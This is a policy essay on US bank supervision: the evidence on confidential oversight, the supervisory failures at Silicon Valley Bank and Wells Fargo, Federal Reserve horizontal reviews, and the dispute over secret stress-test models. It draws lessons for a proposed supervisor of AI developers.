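Confidential supervision does seem to make banks safer. This is hard to prove because supervisors spend the most time on troubled banks, so a simple comparison would make their attention look harmful. Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, avoided this problem by using the Federal Reserve's division of the country into 12 districts. A bank with $20 billion in assets might be one of the largest in one district but rank much lower in another. Liberty Street Economics (2016), the New York Fed's research blog, reported that the top five banking companies in a district received 15% to 50% more supervisory hours than similarly sized companies outside the top five.

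Hirtle and colleagues compared top-ranked banks with similar banks elsewhere. The top-ranked banks, which received more attention from supervisors, had less risky loans, less volatile results and smaller losses in performance when the industry did badly, but they did not grow more slowly or earn less. A bank that dominates its district might have more influence over its supervisors, but that would tend to hide the benefits of supervision, so it is unlikely to explain these results. Byambaa, Hirtle and Kovner (2020) found that the differences arose mainly during recessions, so the benefits of supervision may take years to appear.

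All of these banks were under the same secrecy rules, however, so the study supports the view that private supervision works but offers no evidence that public supervision would work less well. Kleymenova and Tomy address that question more directly, and their results suggest otherwise, since banks under public orders improved their capital ratios and asset quality. Part of the improvement in capital ratios may be arithmetic, because a bank that loses deposits shrinks, and the same capital then covers fewer assets.

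Public enforcement orders help outsiders hold supervisors to account only if supervisors issue them. In July 2026, Banking Dive reported on a study by Aaron Klein and Cameron Connell of the Brookings Institution. The study found that the Federal Reserve's formal enforcement actions had fallen by about half since the COVID-19 pandemic. The number of banks the Federal Reserve supervised had fallen by less than the number supervised by the OCC or the FDIC. If the Federal Reserve is handling more problems privately, outsiders can't tell whether it is handling them well.

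### Silicon Valley Bank

Critics who think secrecy lets supervisors avoid hard decisions cite Silicon Valley Bank as their main example. When it failed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings on safety and soundness, three times the average for similar banks, according to Reg Report's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023). In April 2023, the Federal Reserve released more than two dozen confidential documents about the bank, together with a review led by Michael Barr, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision.

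The review blamed the bank's managers first, but it also found that supervisors had not fully grasped how vulnerable the bank was becoming as it grew. The Federal Reserve (2023) acknowledged that when supervisors did identify problems, they did not do enough to make the bank fix them. The review put some of the blame on policy. After a 2018 law eased regulation, the Federal Reserve had lowered its standards for such banks and promoted "a less assertive supervisory approach" (quoted in the Baker City Herald).

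A second review, independent of the first, reached a different conclusion about the cause of SVB's failure. Barr's successor, Michelle Bowman, announced its initial findings in September 2026. According to Law360's *Fed 'Risk Aversion' Contributed To SVB's Failure, Report Says*, the review blamed a "culture of risk aversion" among supervisors and decisions spread across too many people. It rejected deregulation and social media as explanations.

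Bowman gave more detail in a speech that the Federal Reserve published on October 15. EconoTimes' *Fed supervisors knew SVB risks nine months before failure, Bowman says* (2026) reported that frontline examiners, specialists and senior officials all knew of the bank's exposure to rising interest rates and sudden withdrawals at least nine months before it failed. Nobody was sure who had the authority to act. Between 2019 and its failure, the bank received 54 MRAs and matters requiring immediate attention (MRIAs). Most concerned its processes, governance and controls, and none required it to deal with those two core risks. In an earlier speech, published by the BIS, an organization of central banks, Bowman concluded that "more findings do not equal better supervision".

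Each account suits the policy of the official who presented it. Barr wanted stronger regulation, while Bowman wants supervisors to focus on a smaller number of serious financial risks. The second review is still preliminary. But both reviews found that supervisors knew about important weaknesses and failed to get them fixed in time, so confidential supervision did not produce the quick fixes that its defenders promise.

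Publicity might have helped. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Bank Regulation and Supervision Can Weaken Financial Stability* (2024) suggests that outsiders who knew more about the bank's position could have raised the alarm when supervisors did not. Kleymenova and Tomy's results also give some reason to think that supervisors under public scrutiny would have acted sooner.

This argument has two problems. First, the bank's published accounts already showed that its bonds had lost a great deal of value, and most investors and depositors paid little attention until the last few days. Second, none of the 54 findings demanded a remedy for the core risks, so publishing them would mostly have revealed weak internal processes. The number of findings might have alarmed people, but it could also have brought on the run that eventually destroyed the bank.

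Prescott and Slivinski suggest auditing the supervisor after a bank fails. By then, confidentiality is no longer needed to keep the bank candid, and the files show who knew what. The drawback is that the lessons come after the damage. More than three years after SVB failed, Bowman was still describing how the Federal Reserve planned to restructure its supervision, in testimony the Fed published on November 30, 2026, as EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure* (2026) reported.

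### The critics in government

Some of the people in charge of secrecy have recently criticized it sharply. In a January speech, *Modernizing supervision and regulation*, Bowman (2026) complained that the category of confidential supervisory information (CSI) has become so broad that it stops banks from helping one another. If a bank's latest information about a fraud includes CSI, the rules can forbid the bank to warn others, even when the warning would make every bank safer. Fear of criminal penalties also discourages banks from working together on computer security. Bowman added that secrecy can "shield abusive supervisory behaviors", and was considering limited exemptions.

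Defenders of secrecy can reply that banks are already allowed to share their own records of a fraud. A narrow exemption for fraud and cyber threats would let banks share warnings that draw on something an examiner wrote, while keeping examination reports confidential.

Secrecy makes abuse harder to challenge, because a bank that can't show anyone an examiner's letter has trouble proving that the letter was improper. In a June letter to the banking agencies, Senator Bill Hagerty (2026) accepted that confidentiality helps banks and regulators speak candidly, but accused agencies of using it to escape oversight, citing FDIC letters that discouraged banks from cryptocurrency business.

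Hagerty's other example involved a member of Congress. In 2022 Senator Pat Toomey, then the senior Republican on the Senate Banking Committee, asked the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City why a firm had lost its master account, which gives direct access to the Federal Reserve's payment systems. The Reserve Bank's president refused to tell him, saying in part that the information was CSI. According to Toomey's staff, she had previously acknowledged that it was not.

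Hagerty wants to let banks share CSI in confidence with the Treasury secretary and members of Congress. Prescott's argument gives little reason to object, because disclosure that stays confidential wouldn't prompt depositors to withdraw money or investors to sell shares. A defender of the current rules could still worry that the information would leak, and that banks would show lawmakers only the documents that make their examiners look bad.

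Hagerty also asked the agencies to consider letting banks share CSI with merger partners and with each other under confidentiality agreements, and the OCC and FDIC have since proposed part of this. Prescott's argument is stronger here because a merger partner can insist on seeing the rating and treat a refusal as bad news, so a bank that is allowed to share its rating soon has to.

### Firms without depositors

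Runs threaten only banks and a few other businesses that owe money on demand. An AI developer's investors can't ask for their money back overnight, so an AI supervisor could not justify secrecy as a way to prevent runs.

The candor argument depends less on depositors. It applies whenever some outsider's reaction would hurt the firm, and a developer that reports a dangerous test result might fear lawsuits, canceled contracts or rivals learning from its methods. Prescott's reasoning about voluntary disclosure would also apply if a supervisor graded developers on safety, since those with good grades would want to advertise them.

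Unlike a bad loan, a finding that a model is dangerously good at hacking may help its developer in the market, because it also shows customers and investors that the model is very powerful. OpenAI voluntarily announced its own finding about Astra in August 2026. Developers may be more anxious to hide weak security or a botched test than a high score, and a supervisor would need them to be candid about all three.

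Any agency can also write cautiously when it expects criticism, or put off an unpleasant decision when nobody is watching. The confusion over who could act on Silicon Valley Bank had nothing to do with the nature of deposits, so a supervisor that received an alarming AI test result could lose nine months to similar confusion.

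## How horizontal reviews compare rival banks

In a horizontal review, supervisors ask several banks the same questions and compare the answers. An examiner who sees only one bank can tell how it checks its borrowers' finances, but not whether those checks are unusually weak. The AI proposal relies on comparing developers in the same way.

The Federal Reserve relies on these reviews most for the eight giant US banking groups. It supervises them through a program named after the Large Institution Supervision Coordinating Committee (LISCC), a group of senior officials who advise on the program. Each bank has a dedicated supervisory team, and specialist teams cover subjects such as capital and liquidity across all eight. The Federal Reserve's *LISCC Program Supervisory Cycle* describes horizontal examinations as "a hallmark" of the program. A separate program covers other US banks with at least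 $100 billion in assets and large foreign banks, and some reviews include banks from both programs.

### From the choice of subject to the letters

In December 2025 and January 2026, the Federal Reserve published redacted versions of its examiners' manuals. The *LISCC Program Operating Manual* (2025) covers the eight giant banks, and the *Large Financial Institution (LFI) Supervision Operating Manual* (2022) covers reviews that span both programs. Both predate the principles of October 2025, which changed some of the practices described below.

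A committee of senior officials approves each year's examinations for all eight banks together. Some examinations are compulsory. Planners choose the rest by looking for subjects that worry a specialist team or that examiners haven't covered recently. They also look for subjects that have caused trouble at the bank or one of its peers, so a failure at one bank can be reason enough to examine the other seven.

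The lead examiner then writes a memo that lists the banks, the questions to answer and the records to test. Program leaders must discuss it at least 50 days before the examination starts. A bank's dedicated team can ask for changes, for instance if the bank is already fixing a problem that the review would cover.

Suppose the subject is lending to hedge funds. The same examiners might visit all eight banks, which is called a common team. This suits a new activity that supervisors don't understand well, because the same people see every bank's approach. Or a different team might examine each bank using the same list of questions, which is called a common scope. This makes better use of people who know each bank, but the teams may judge similar evidence differently.

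In a review that spans both programs, the lead examiners write one template for the information request letters so that the banks' answers can be compared. The examiner in charge at each bank adapts the template, so the requests are similar but not always identical. The letters go out at least 37 days before the examination, and banks typically send their documents a week before it starts.

The Federal Reserve is more cautious about sending banks identical questions outside examinations. In a topical study, which gathers information without judging any bank, sending the same questions to two or more banks within a year generally requires advance approval. Requests for data that banks already keep for their own purposes are exempt. Such data are easier to request but harder to compare, because each bank may measure things differently. An AI supervisor would also have to choose between collecting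 developers' existing test results and asking them all to run a new test.

After the visits, each examiner writes a memo with conclusions on the assigned questions. The examiner in charge may comment on the memo but may not change its conclusions, so the examiner's original view stays on file even if someone senior disagrees. The examiner in charge then summarizes the results for that bank, and the leader of the whole review writes a memo comparing the banks. For the eight giant banks, examiners grade each subject as satisfactory, needs improvement or unsatisfactory. An unsatisfactory grade means that the weaknesses need the board's immediate attention and that examiners doubt management's ability to fix them.

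Officials settle the findings in meetings called vettings. A review that spans both programs usually has two rounds. The first covers one bank at a time, and in the second a steering group of roughly five to ten officials considers the findings from all the banks. If examiners want to give one bank a matter requiring attention (MRA) for a weakness they let pass at another, the steering group should notice.

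Examiners who disagree can put their objections on record. The steering group's chairs seek agreement and, if they can't get it, refer the dispute to senior Board officials. For the eight giant banks, the manual also lists the person accountable for each decision. Silicon Valley Bank, where supervisory authority was unclear, was not in the program for those eight banks.

Finally, each bank gets its own letter. Examiners add their findings about that bank to a common template, a separate group checks the wording, and the dedicated team sends the letter within 60 days of the end of the examination. In reviews that span both programs, the bank has 45 days to reply with a plan for fixing any problems.

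Horizontal reviews are slow. Preparation usually begins 8 to 12 weeks before an examination, so preparing and writing up can add four or five months to the examination itself. When a problem is urgent, the manual for the eight giant banks favors examining a single bank. An expedited examination may need only three to five examiners, an email instead of a formal letter, and little or no transaction testing. An AI supervisor would need a faster way to compare developers, because an urgent finding about one model is a strong reason to check other developers' models quickly.

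### What a bank learns about its peers

A bank's letter covers its own results. The Federal Reserve's 2022 manual forbids examiners to share their internal memos with banks, including the memo that compares the banks. But examiners have several ways to pass on general lessons.

Supervisors can attach an appendix on the "range of practice", the various ways banks handle the same task. They can also warn every bank about a weakness they have seen at several, and ask each to check for it. Or they can send a "Dear CEO" letter about practices that worry the Federal Reserve at some banks and may exist at others. After its 2022 review of liquidity, for example, the Federal Reserve told banks that wholesale depositors and wealthy clients had become quick to move their money for better interest rates.

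Examiners may also mention a common practice aloud in the closing meeting. In the Federal Reserve's example, they tell a bank that many banks of its size hold a "postmortem" after activating their emergency funding plans. They must make clear that this is only a suggestion and that they won't check whether the bank follows it.

The Federal Reserve has published longer accounts of the range of practice. *Incentive Compensation Practices* (2011) drew on a horizontal review of 25 large banking organizations. Before the financial crisis, bonuses had often rewarded employees for taking risks that hurt their banks years later. Without identifying which bank did what, the report described how banks were responding, for example by holding back part of a bonus and reducing it if the employee's decisions later lost money.

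*Capital Planning at Large Bank Holding Companies* (2013) described stronger and weaker ways to estimate how much capital a bank would need in a recession. One weaker way was to assume a generic recession that ignored the bank's vulnerabilities, such as a concentration in one kind of loan. A bank that did this could recognize its mistake, and other banks could learn from it without knowing which bank had made it.

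Supervisors can also draw general lessons from a single failure. Archegos Capital Management, a firm that invested one family's fortune, used financing from several large banks to make large bets on a few stocks. When it defaulted in March 2021, the banks lost more than $10 billion. That December the Federal Reserve published guidance for banks that had large derivatives businesses and served investment funds, whether or not they had dealt with Archegos. The Fed warned that some banks had accepted incomplete information from Archegos and had not demanded enough collateral, and it urged banks to press their fund clients for more detail.

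The letter did not name the banks, but Credit Suisse and others had already announced their losses, so anonymity protected them very little. The letter did spread the lesson to banks that had lost nothing, but it was not binding and arrived nearly nine months after the default.

### The review that followed the Wells Fargo scandal

The OCC carried out an unusually large horizontal review after a scandal at Wells Fargo, where employees under pressure to meet sales targets had opened accounts that customers had not authorized. Authorities fined the bank $185 million in September 2016, and later reviews found as many as 3.5 million potentially unauthorized accounts, according to the Los Angeles Times (2018).

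Thomas Curry, then head of the OCC, ordered examiners to review sales practices at all the large and midsize banks the agency supervised. The review ran from October 2016 to December 2017 and covered more than 40 banks. Examiners looked for unauthorized accounts and studied the sales quotas and bonuses that might encourage them. Joseph Otting, who took over the OCC near the end of the review, described the results to Congress at a June 2018 hearing, recorded in the House Financial Services Committee's *Financial Industry Regulation* (2018).

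The banks opened between 500 million and 600 million accounts during the three years under review. The OCC flagged fewer than 20,000 of them, and less than half of those were unauthorized, which is at most about one in 50,000 of all accounts opened. Otting concluded that the problem was not systemic, but he also said that banks lacked good, documented procedures for opening accounts. Poor records would make it harder to establish whether a customer had agreed.

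Examiners issued 252 MRAs to individual banks, an average of about six each, telling them to improve their policies, procedures and controls. The OCC had closed a fifth of them by the time of the hearing. American Banker's *Wells Fargo not alone* reports that the OCC had also issued five industry-wide MRAs. Its only source for them is Dan Ryan, a consultant at the accounting firm PwC whom the OCC had briefed on the results, and he would not disclose what they covered. An industry-wide finding would be the closest parallel in this case to the common requirement in the AI proposal.

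The OCC took no public enforcement action as a result of the review. It refused to name the banks where it had found unauthorized accounts and at first did not plan to publish even its general conclusions. Under pressure from Congress, Otting sent lawmakers a six-page letter that named no banks. American Banker's *Banks took wide-ranging actions to head off more sales abuses* reported that eight Democratic senators still wanted details, because investors and the public could not tell whether misconduct like Wells Fargo's was industry-wide.

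Representative Stephen Lynch objected that investigating banks without holding them publicly accountable created "a moral hazard", since a bank that expects a private letter has less reason to avoid misconduct. The OCC answered that a bank that failed to fix its problems in time could still face public enforcement.

Fear of bank runs and the need for candor are reasons not to name the banks, but they hardly justify withholding a summary that doesn't name them. American Banker's *Public deserves to know results of OCC sales practices inquiry* made this point and noted that Canada had published a review of its six largest banks. The briefing for PwC also weakened the OCC's position, because it meant that a firm that often worked for big banks knew more about the results than bank customers did.

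Some banks began contacting customers to confirm new accounts, and some withheld bonuses until the customer used the account. Others hired more mystery shoppers or rewarded teams instead of individuals. Otting's letter said the "vast majority" had strengthened their controls. But the punishment of Wells Fargo gave every bank a reason to do this anyway, so it is hard to know how much of the change the review caused.

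### Why the OCC was slow at Wells Fargo

The OCC reviewed more than 40 banks in about 15 months, but it had taken years to act at the bank with the worst problem. The Treasury Department's inspector general traces the delay in a 2020 audit, *Prior to 2015, OCC Missed Opportunities to Analyze and Address Inappropriate Sales*.

In December 2009 an OCC examiner read a Wells Fargo report that listed 521 complaints of sales misconduct made to the bank's ethics hotline. The examiner asked senior managers about them the next month, and one executive said there were so many because the bank's culture encouraged valid complaints. The Los Angeles Times reported on the fake accounts in late 2013, but the OCC did not examine how the bank oversaw its sales practices until 2015.

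Examiners gave the auditors five explanations:

- They concentrated on the largest risks, and they considered sales practices a small one because banks don't fail over deposit products.
- They had more urgent work after the financial crisis.
- They were short of staff.
- They planned examinations 6 to 18 months ahead and found the plans hard to change.
- The bank had a solid reputation, so its managers' answers seemed reasonable.

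The inspector general was not fully persuaded and pointed out that the OCC's own handbook provided for updating plans during the year as risks changed.

An earlier horizontal review, in November 2011, also failed to solve the problem. The OCC examined how Wells Fargo guarded against unfair and deceptive practices, and concluded that the bank faced a high risk of such practices and had no effective program to manage it. Examiners waited more than two years, until January 2014, to tell the bank because they wanted to finish related work first. Under the Federal Reserve's manual, their letter to the bank would have been due within 60 days of the end of the examination.

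Wells Fargo wasn't candid with its examiners, even though what it told them was confidential. In a 2020 agreement with the Justice Department, the bank admitted that some leaders of its retail business had played down the problem to OCC examiners in 2015. The OCC had been relying on the bank's explanations for years. Comparing complaints at Wells Fargo with those at similar banks might have given examiners a reason to doubt those explanations.

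### Evidence on pooling and consistency

Supervisors who combine confidential information from many banks can learn things that outsiders don't know. Peek, Rosengren and Tootell (1999), in *Is Bank Supervision Central to Monetary Policy?*, tested whether confidential bank ratings could improve economic forecasts. They measured the share of bank assets held by banks with the worst rating, a 5. Adding this figure made forecasts of unemployment and inflation more accurate, including those by the Federal Reserve's own staff. The forecasters already had a great deal of economic data, so the ratings evidently contained information that data lacked.

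One troubled bank is weak evidence about the national economy, but a growing number may mean that lending is about to shrink. The same reasoning could apply to AI. A jump in one model's hacking ability might be a quirk of its training, but similar jumps at four developers would suggest that others were about to follow. The extension to AI is an inference, however. The study also used ratings from ordinary examinations, so it supports pooling findings in general more than horizontal reviews in particular.

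Pooled findings are useful only if supervisors judge banks by similar standards, and often they don't. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) studied state-chartered banks, which state and federal supervisors take turns examining. The rotation follows a fixed schedule, so a change of supervisor is not a response to a change in the bank's health. Federal supervisors lowered ratings almost twice as often as state supervisors did.

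Banks reported more bad loans and held more capital under federal supervisors than under state supervisors, and banks failed more often in states with more lenient supervisors. The researchers traced some of the leniency to weaker resources and to state officials' concern for the local economy.

A horizontal review should reduce this inconsistency because the same officials consider all the findings together, but neither study tested that directly. If several national agencies supervised AI developers, a joint review could be harder to arrange, and the agencies would also be tempted to treat local companies leniently.

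### When the best practice becomes the rule

Comparison can also be unfair to banks. Suppose one of eight banks phones every new customer to confirm that the account is genuine. Examiners who admire this may ask the other seven why they don't do it. Once all eight make the calls, one may adopt a more elaborate check, and examiners may come to expect that too. The standard keeps rising although no agency has written a rule, invited comments on it or weighed its cost.

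Something similar could have happened after the OCC's sales review. A former OCC official who was advising banks on the review told American Banker that the agency could now compare their responses, and that banks that had changed less than their peers might have to do more. The Federal Reserve's 2013 report on capital planning is subtitled "Supervisory Expectations and Range of Current Practice", and a bank reading about both in one document could easily treat the strongest practice as an expectation.

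At the 2018 hearing, Representative Blaine Luetkemeyer complained that examiners were treating guidance as binding. Otting agreed that "rules are rules and guidance is guidance", and said he had sent examiners memos saying so. Luetkemeyer also wanted guidance documents to state that banks would not be punished for departing from them. Otting agreed only to consider it.

Rising standards are sometimes justified. In 2010 the OCC issued an MRA telling Wells Fargo to build a company-wide system for managing complaints, and in 2013 it closed the MRA because the bank had met the most important requirements. By then, Treasury OIG noted, regulators' expectations and industry standards had risen significantly, so the OCC kept tracking the bank's work on complaints under another plan, which might have seemed unfair to the bank. Complaints were the best evidence of the fake accounts, and a better system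 for analyzing them could have exposed the accounts earlier.

Defenders of peer comparison can also say that it shows what is feasible. If seven banks can run a safeguard at a reasonable cost, the eighth will struggle to argue that it is impractical. A single bank's example is weaker evidence, since that bank may be richer or face different risks.

### The October 2025 principles

The Federal Reserve has since sided largely with the banks. Aiken and Williams (2025), in *Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles*, gave its staff new instructions on October 29, 2025, and the Board released them to the public three weeks later. The accounting firm KPMG lists three changes to horizontal reviews of large banks:

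- A review may go ahead only if the deputy director of supervision decides that its benefits to the banks' safety or to US financial stability outweigh its costs.
- Examiners must measure banks against supervisory expectations, not against the best practice among their peers.
- The Federal Reserve must give the reviewed banks the results in confidence, including comparisons between them.

The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell reads the first change as "a presumption against conducting horizontal reviews". That presumption could discourage reviews of subjects that supervisors know little about, because nobody can estimate the benefits well in advance. The older manual recommends common-team reviews for such subjects.

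The ban on using best practice as the standard addresses the banks' main complaint, but the ban works only if supervisors have clear expectations. If a rule requires only "sound" risk management, examiners will still learn what that means partly by seeing what other banks do. AI supervisors would have even fewer settled standards to apply.

Disclosing the comparisons makes the process fairer, since a bank can see whether examiners have treated it like its peers. Banks also learn more about their rivals than the older manuals allowed. The comparisons would presumably omit names, given the Federal Reserve's disclosure rule. Even without names, an AI developer that learned it had the lowest of five scores on a test of hacking ability would know that all four rivals had scored higher.

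The 2026 update to the principles mostly refined them, and its main changes affected supervisory criticisms and enforcement, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Federal Reserve Board Clarifies and Amplifies Supervisory Operating Principles* (2026). The Federal Reserve is also making a larger change to its organization. Berry (2026) reported in *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision* that it is dividing its supervision into five regions, each with one leader. A review of banks in several regions will still need someone with authority over all those regions to choose the subject and settle disagreements.

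According to Orrick (2025), the principles also direct examiners to focus on risks that could materially affect a bank's finances rather than on shortcomings in procedures and paperwork. When the Federal Reserve (2025) released them, Bowman said the aim was to sharpen supervisors' focus, not narrow it. The findings at Silicon Valley Bank support her case. But similar reasoning once led OCC examiners to neglect sales practices at Wells Fargo, because those practices were unlikely to make a bank fail.

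## How stress tests hold rival banks to one measure

Two examiners in a horizontal review can read the same files and reach different judgments, whereas a stress test produces a number for each bank. The Federal Reserve calculates how much capital each large bank would lose in a hypothetical recession, using the same scenario and models for all of them. It publishes the results with the banks' names, while ordinary supervision keeps findings confidential. Until recently, however, nobody outside the Federal Reserve knew exactly how it calculated them.

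### From the 2009 test to the annual tests

By early 2009, investors no longer believed banks' estimates of their own losses and couldn't tell which banks would survive a deeper recession. The Federal Reserve and the other banking agencies estimated how such a recession would affect the 19 largest US bank holding companies, and in May they published the results for each one. Ten of the 19 needed more capital, about $75 billion in total. Bank of America had the largest shortfall, at about $34 billion, while JPMorgan Chase had none.

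In *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (2025), Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor who worked at the Treasury during the 2009 stress test, called the test "an ad hoc measure to reverse a loss of confidence". Confidence did return, and most of the ten banks with shortfalls raised the money from investors. But the Treasury had promised to supply capital to any bank that couldn't raise it, so people had less reason to flee a bank with a published shortfall. The episode is therefore only weak evidence that a supervisor with no money to offer can publish bad news safely.

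The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made stress tests a legal requirement. Under a 2018 amendment, the Federal Reserve must test bank holding companies with at least $250 billion in assets every year. It generally tests those with $100 billion to $250 billion every other year. Each June it publishes every tested bank's projected losses, revenues and capital ratios, according to the Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025). The tested banks have more than doubled their common equity ratios since 2009. Regulators also tightened other capital rules over that period, so it is hard to say how much the tests contributed.

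### How the Federal Reserve calculates a result

The test measures a capital ratio, which is a bank's capital divided by its assets, with riskier assets counting for more. A bank with $13 billion of capital and $100 billion of risk-weighted assets has a ratio of 13%.

The Federal Reserve first invents a severe recession. It chooses a path for unemployment and then sets growth, house prices, interest rates and other variables to fit. Banks report their loans, securities and income on standard forms. Twenty-one models then turn the scenario and the banks' data into a projection of each bank's capital ratio over nine quarters. Some of the models estimate losses on loans, others estimate trading losses or revenue, and the rest combine these estimates. Banks with large trading businesses also face a shock to market prices, and for some of them the Federal Reserve assumes that their largest trading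 partner defaults.

Several choices keep the results comparable. The Federal Reserve uses its own projections, so a bank cannot improve its results with optimistic forecasts. It also assumes that each bank's balance sheet stays the same size throughout the recession, because a bank could otherwise "shrink to health" by refusing to lend. This comparability means that the models leave out much that is specific to each bank. For instance, a bank that plans to sell a risky business next year gets no credit for the plan.

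The biggest banks also have to run the Federal Reserve's scenario through their own models (Labonte, 2023, *Enhanced Prudential Regulation of Large Banks*). Supervisors can then compare a bank's view of its risks with their own.

### One formula, a different requirement for each bank

Since 2020 the Federal Reserve has used the results to set a stress capital buffer, an amount of capital that a bank must hold above the ordinary minimum. The formula is:

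Stress capital buffer = (starting capital ratio − lowest projected capital ratio) + four quarters of planned dividends

Every term is a percentage of risk-weighted assets, and the buffer can't be lower than 2.5%. An invented Bank A starts with a ratio of 13.0%, which falls to 9.6% in the worst quarter of the scenario, a decline of 3.4 percentage points. Adding planned dividends of 0.5% brings its buffer to 3.9%. If Bank A has $500 billion of risk-weighted assets, the buffer is $19.5 billion. The table adds two more invented banks.

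| | Bank A | Bank B | Bank C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting capital ratio | 13.0% | 11.5% | 15.0% |
| Lowest projected ratio | 9.6% | 10.3% | 8.8% |
| Decline | 3.4% | 1.2% | 6.2% |
| Planned dividends | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Decline plus dividends | 3.9% | 1.6% | 6.5% |
| Stress capital buffer | 3.9% | 2.5% | 6.5% |
| Buffer plus the 4.5% minimum | 8.4% | 7.0% | 11.0% |

Bank C starts with the most capital and ends up with the highest requirement, because the buffer depends on how far the ratio falls, not where it starts. Perhaps Bank C makes a lot of credit card loans, which go bad quickly in a recession. Bank B would lose so little that the 2.5% floor applies.

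The requirement enforces itself to a large extent. If Bank A's actual ratio slips below 8.4%, it faces automatic limits on dividends and share buybacks, and the limits tighten as the ratio falls further. (The eight giant banks must also hold a surcharge for their size and importance.)

The stress test is the closest thing in American banking to the common requirement in the AI proposal. All the banks face the same hypothetical recession and the same formula, so none can complain that a rival had a more lenient examiner. Banks still complain that the models are too harsh on their kind of business.

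### When the Federal Reserve could reject a bank's plan

For most of the 2010s the test also involved judgment. Each year, every large bank sent the Federal Reserve a capital plan covering its dividends, buybacks and how it would stay above the minimum in a crisis. The Federal Reserve could reject the plan because the numbers fell short or because the bank's methods were poor. A bank whose plan was rejected could not pay dividends or buy back shares until the Federal Reserve approved a new one.

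The Federal Reserve's *Qualitative Assessment Framework, Process, and Summary of Results* describes how it judged banks' capital planning methods in 2018. Banks submitted their plans in April, and supervisors studied them for three months. They rated each bank in six areas, including governance, internal controls and the design of its own scenarios, drawing partly on that year's horizontal examinations of capital planning. A national committee checked the ratings for consistency, and the Board of Governors made the final decision. The committee also grouped banks by their ratings, but being in the lowest group was not in itself a reason to reject a bank's plan.

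In 2018 the Board rejected the capital plan of DB USA, Deutsche Bank's American subsidiary, citing "widespread and critical deficiencies" that included weak data, poor loss forecasts and inadequate internal audit. It objected to the bank's practices, not the amount of capital it held. The Board criticized other banks in private letters, but it publicly outlined DB USA's problems and immediately restricted what the bank could pay its owner.

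The Federal Reserve phased out this kind of rejection between 2017 and 2019, on the grounds that banks' planning had improved. It kept the power to object if one of the eight giant banks plans its capital unreasonably. The stress capital buffer then replaced rejections based on the numbers. Labonte describes the buffer as more lenient in some respects, since banks no longer need capital to cover planned buybacks or growth during the recession. The Federal Reserve estimated that if the buffer had applied in earlier years, the eight giants would have needed between $6 billion less and $84 billion more capital, and the other large banks between $5 billion and $53 billion less.

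A formula is easier to defend than a committee's opinion, but it misses some of the problems that worried the committee. A bank with plenty of capital and unreliable data will usually get a good result until the data problems start to matter.

### The dispute over secret models

Because of the buffer, a change in one model can now raise a bank's capital requirement by billions of dollars even if the bank has done nothing differently. The Federal Reserve at first published only broad descriptions of the models. From 2019 it added some equations, the key variables, and examples of how the models treat hypothetical loan portfolios, but a bank still couldn't reproduce its own result.

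The Bank Policy Institute (2024) and four other trade groups, including the American Bankers Association and the US Chamber of Commerce, sued the Federal Reserve in an Ohio federal court on December 24, 2024. They complained that models "adopted in secret" produced "vacillating and unexplained" capital requirements (quoted in Banking Dive). They wanted the public to be able to comment on the tests' design, as it can on most federal rules. They didn't want to abolish the tests, as Bloomberg Government's *Banks Sue Fed in Challenge to How Stress Tests Are Conducted* (2024) noted. Their objection is serious, because few people would call it fair if an agency used a secret formula to set the emissions cuts required of every factory.

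The standard argument for keeping the models secret is that banks would game them if they could see them. Suppose the Federal Reserve's model underestimates losses on hotel loans in a recession. A bank that knows this can swap other loans for hotel loans, which lowers its required capital buffer while raising its real risk. Tarullo defended secrecy on these grounds in a 2016 speech.

Secrecy doesn't entirely stop banks from gaming the tests. Money and Banking's *Transparent stress tests?* points out that banks can try to predict the scenario, reverse engineer the models and tidy their balance sheets for the reporting date. In 2018, the Federal Reserve found that several banks had bought large trading positions to offset losses from the test's market shock, which suggests that some gaming does happen. Some of those positions may have been sensible protection, but the Federal Reserve worried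 that the banks hadn't considered whether anyone would sell them such protection in a real crisis.

The best analysis of the trade-off is a theoretical one, Leitner and Williams's *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2023), which studies a bank that understands its assets better than the regulator does and wants to take more risk than is good for society. They explain the argument without mathematics in Duke University's *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020).

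A bank might know that a new type of loan would lose 8% of its value in a recession when the regulator's model predicts only 3%. If the regulator publishes the model, the bank will make too many of these loans. If the regulator hides the model, a bank may fear that it predicts 8% and decide not to lend at all, even when the loans would lose only 3% and are useful to the economy. Which mistake is worse depends on the bank. Publishing is better if the bank's fear of failing the test outweighs its appetite for the risky asset.

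If banks are similar, a regulator can keep its stress-test model secret and still encourage useful lending by making the test easier to pass. If they are very different but must all meet one pass mark, a mark low enough to reassure the cautious banks will let the reckless ones take too much risk. Leitner and Williams conclude that the regulator should reveal the model in that case.

The paper also considers partial disclosure. A regulator might tell banks about an asset only when its model rates the asset as very safe. A bank that hears nothing will infer that the model is less favorable and avoid the asset. But banks may then crowd into the assets the regulator has approved. The paper predicts similar crowding into the hypothetical portfolios that the Federal Reserve began publishing in 2019, since a bank that copies one knows roughly how the models will treat it.

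The theory assumes that banks can fail the test, whereas a bank today risks only a larger capital buffer than it expected. Nobody has measured how much secrecy reduces lending or how much disclosure would increase gaming. Still, the theory shows that secrecy can stop gaming and also be arbitrary.

### The Federal Reserve opens its models

On December 23, 2024, the day before the banks sued, the Federal Reserve announced that it would seek public comment on its models and scenarios. A judge paused the case in 2025 at the request of both sides. That October the Federal Reserve published the models in full, including their equations, variables and coefficients, along with the reasons for its choices and the alternatives it had considered. It proposed to do this every year, and to take comments on each scenario and each material change to a model before using it.

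The Federal Reserve would normally publish a draft stress test scenario by October 15, allow at least 30 days for public comment, and publish the final version by February 15, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Sullivan Cromwell Discusses Federal Reserve Capital Stress Testing* (2025). The Federal Reserve argued that outside experts would improve the models, banks would plan better, and investors would understand the results.

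Barr voted against the proposal. Barr (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, gave ten objections, several of which would apply to other published tests:

- Banks will protest when a model is too harsh and keep quiet when it is too lenient, so years of comments will push requirements down.
- A yearly round of public review will make the models slow to change while banks keep inventing products.
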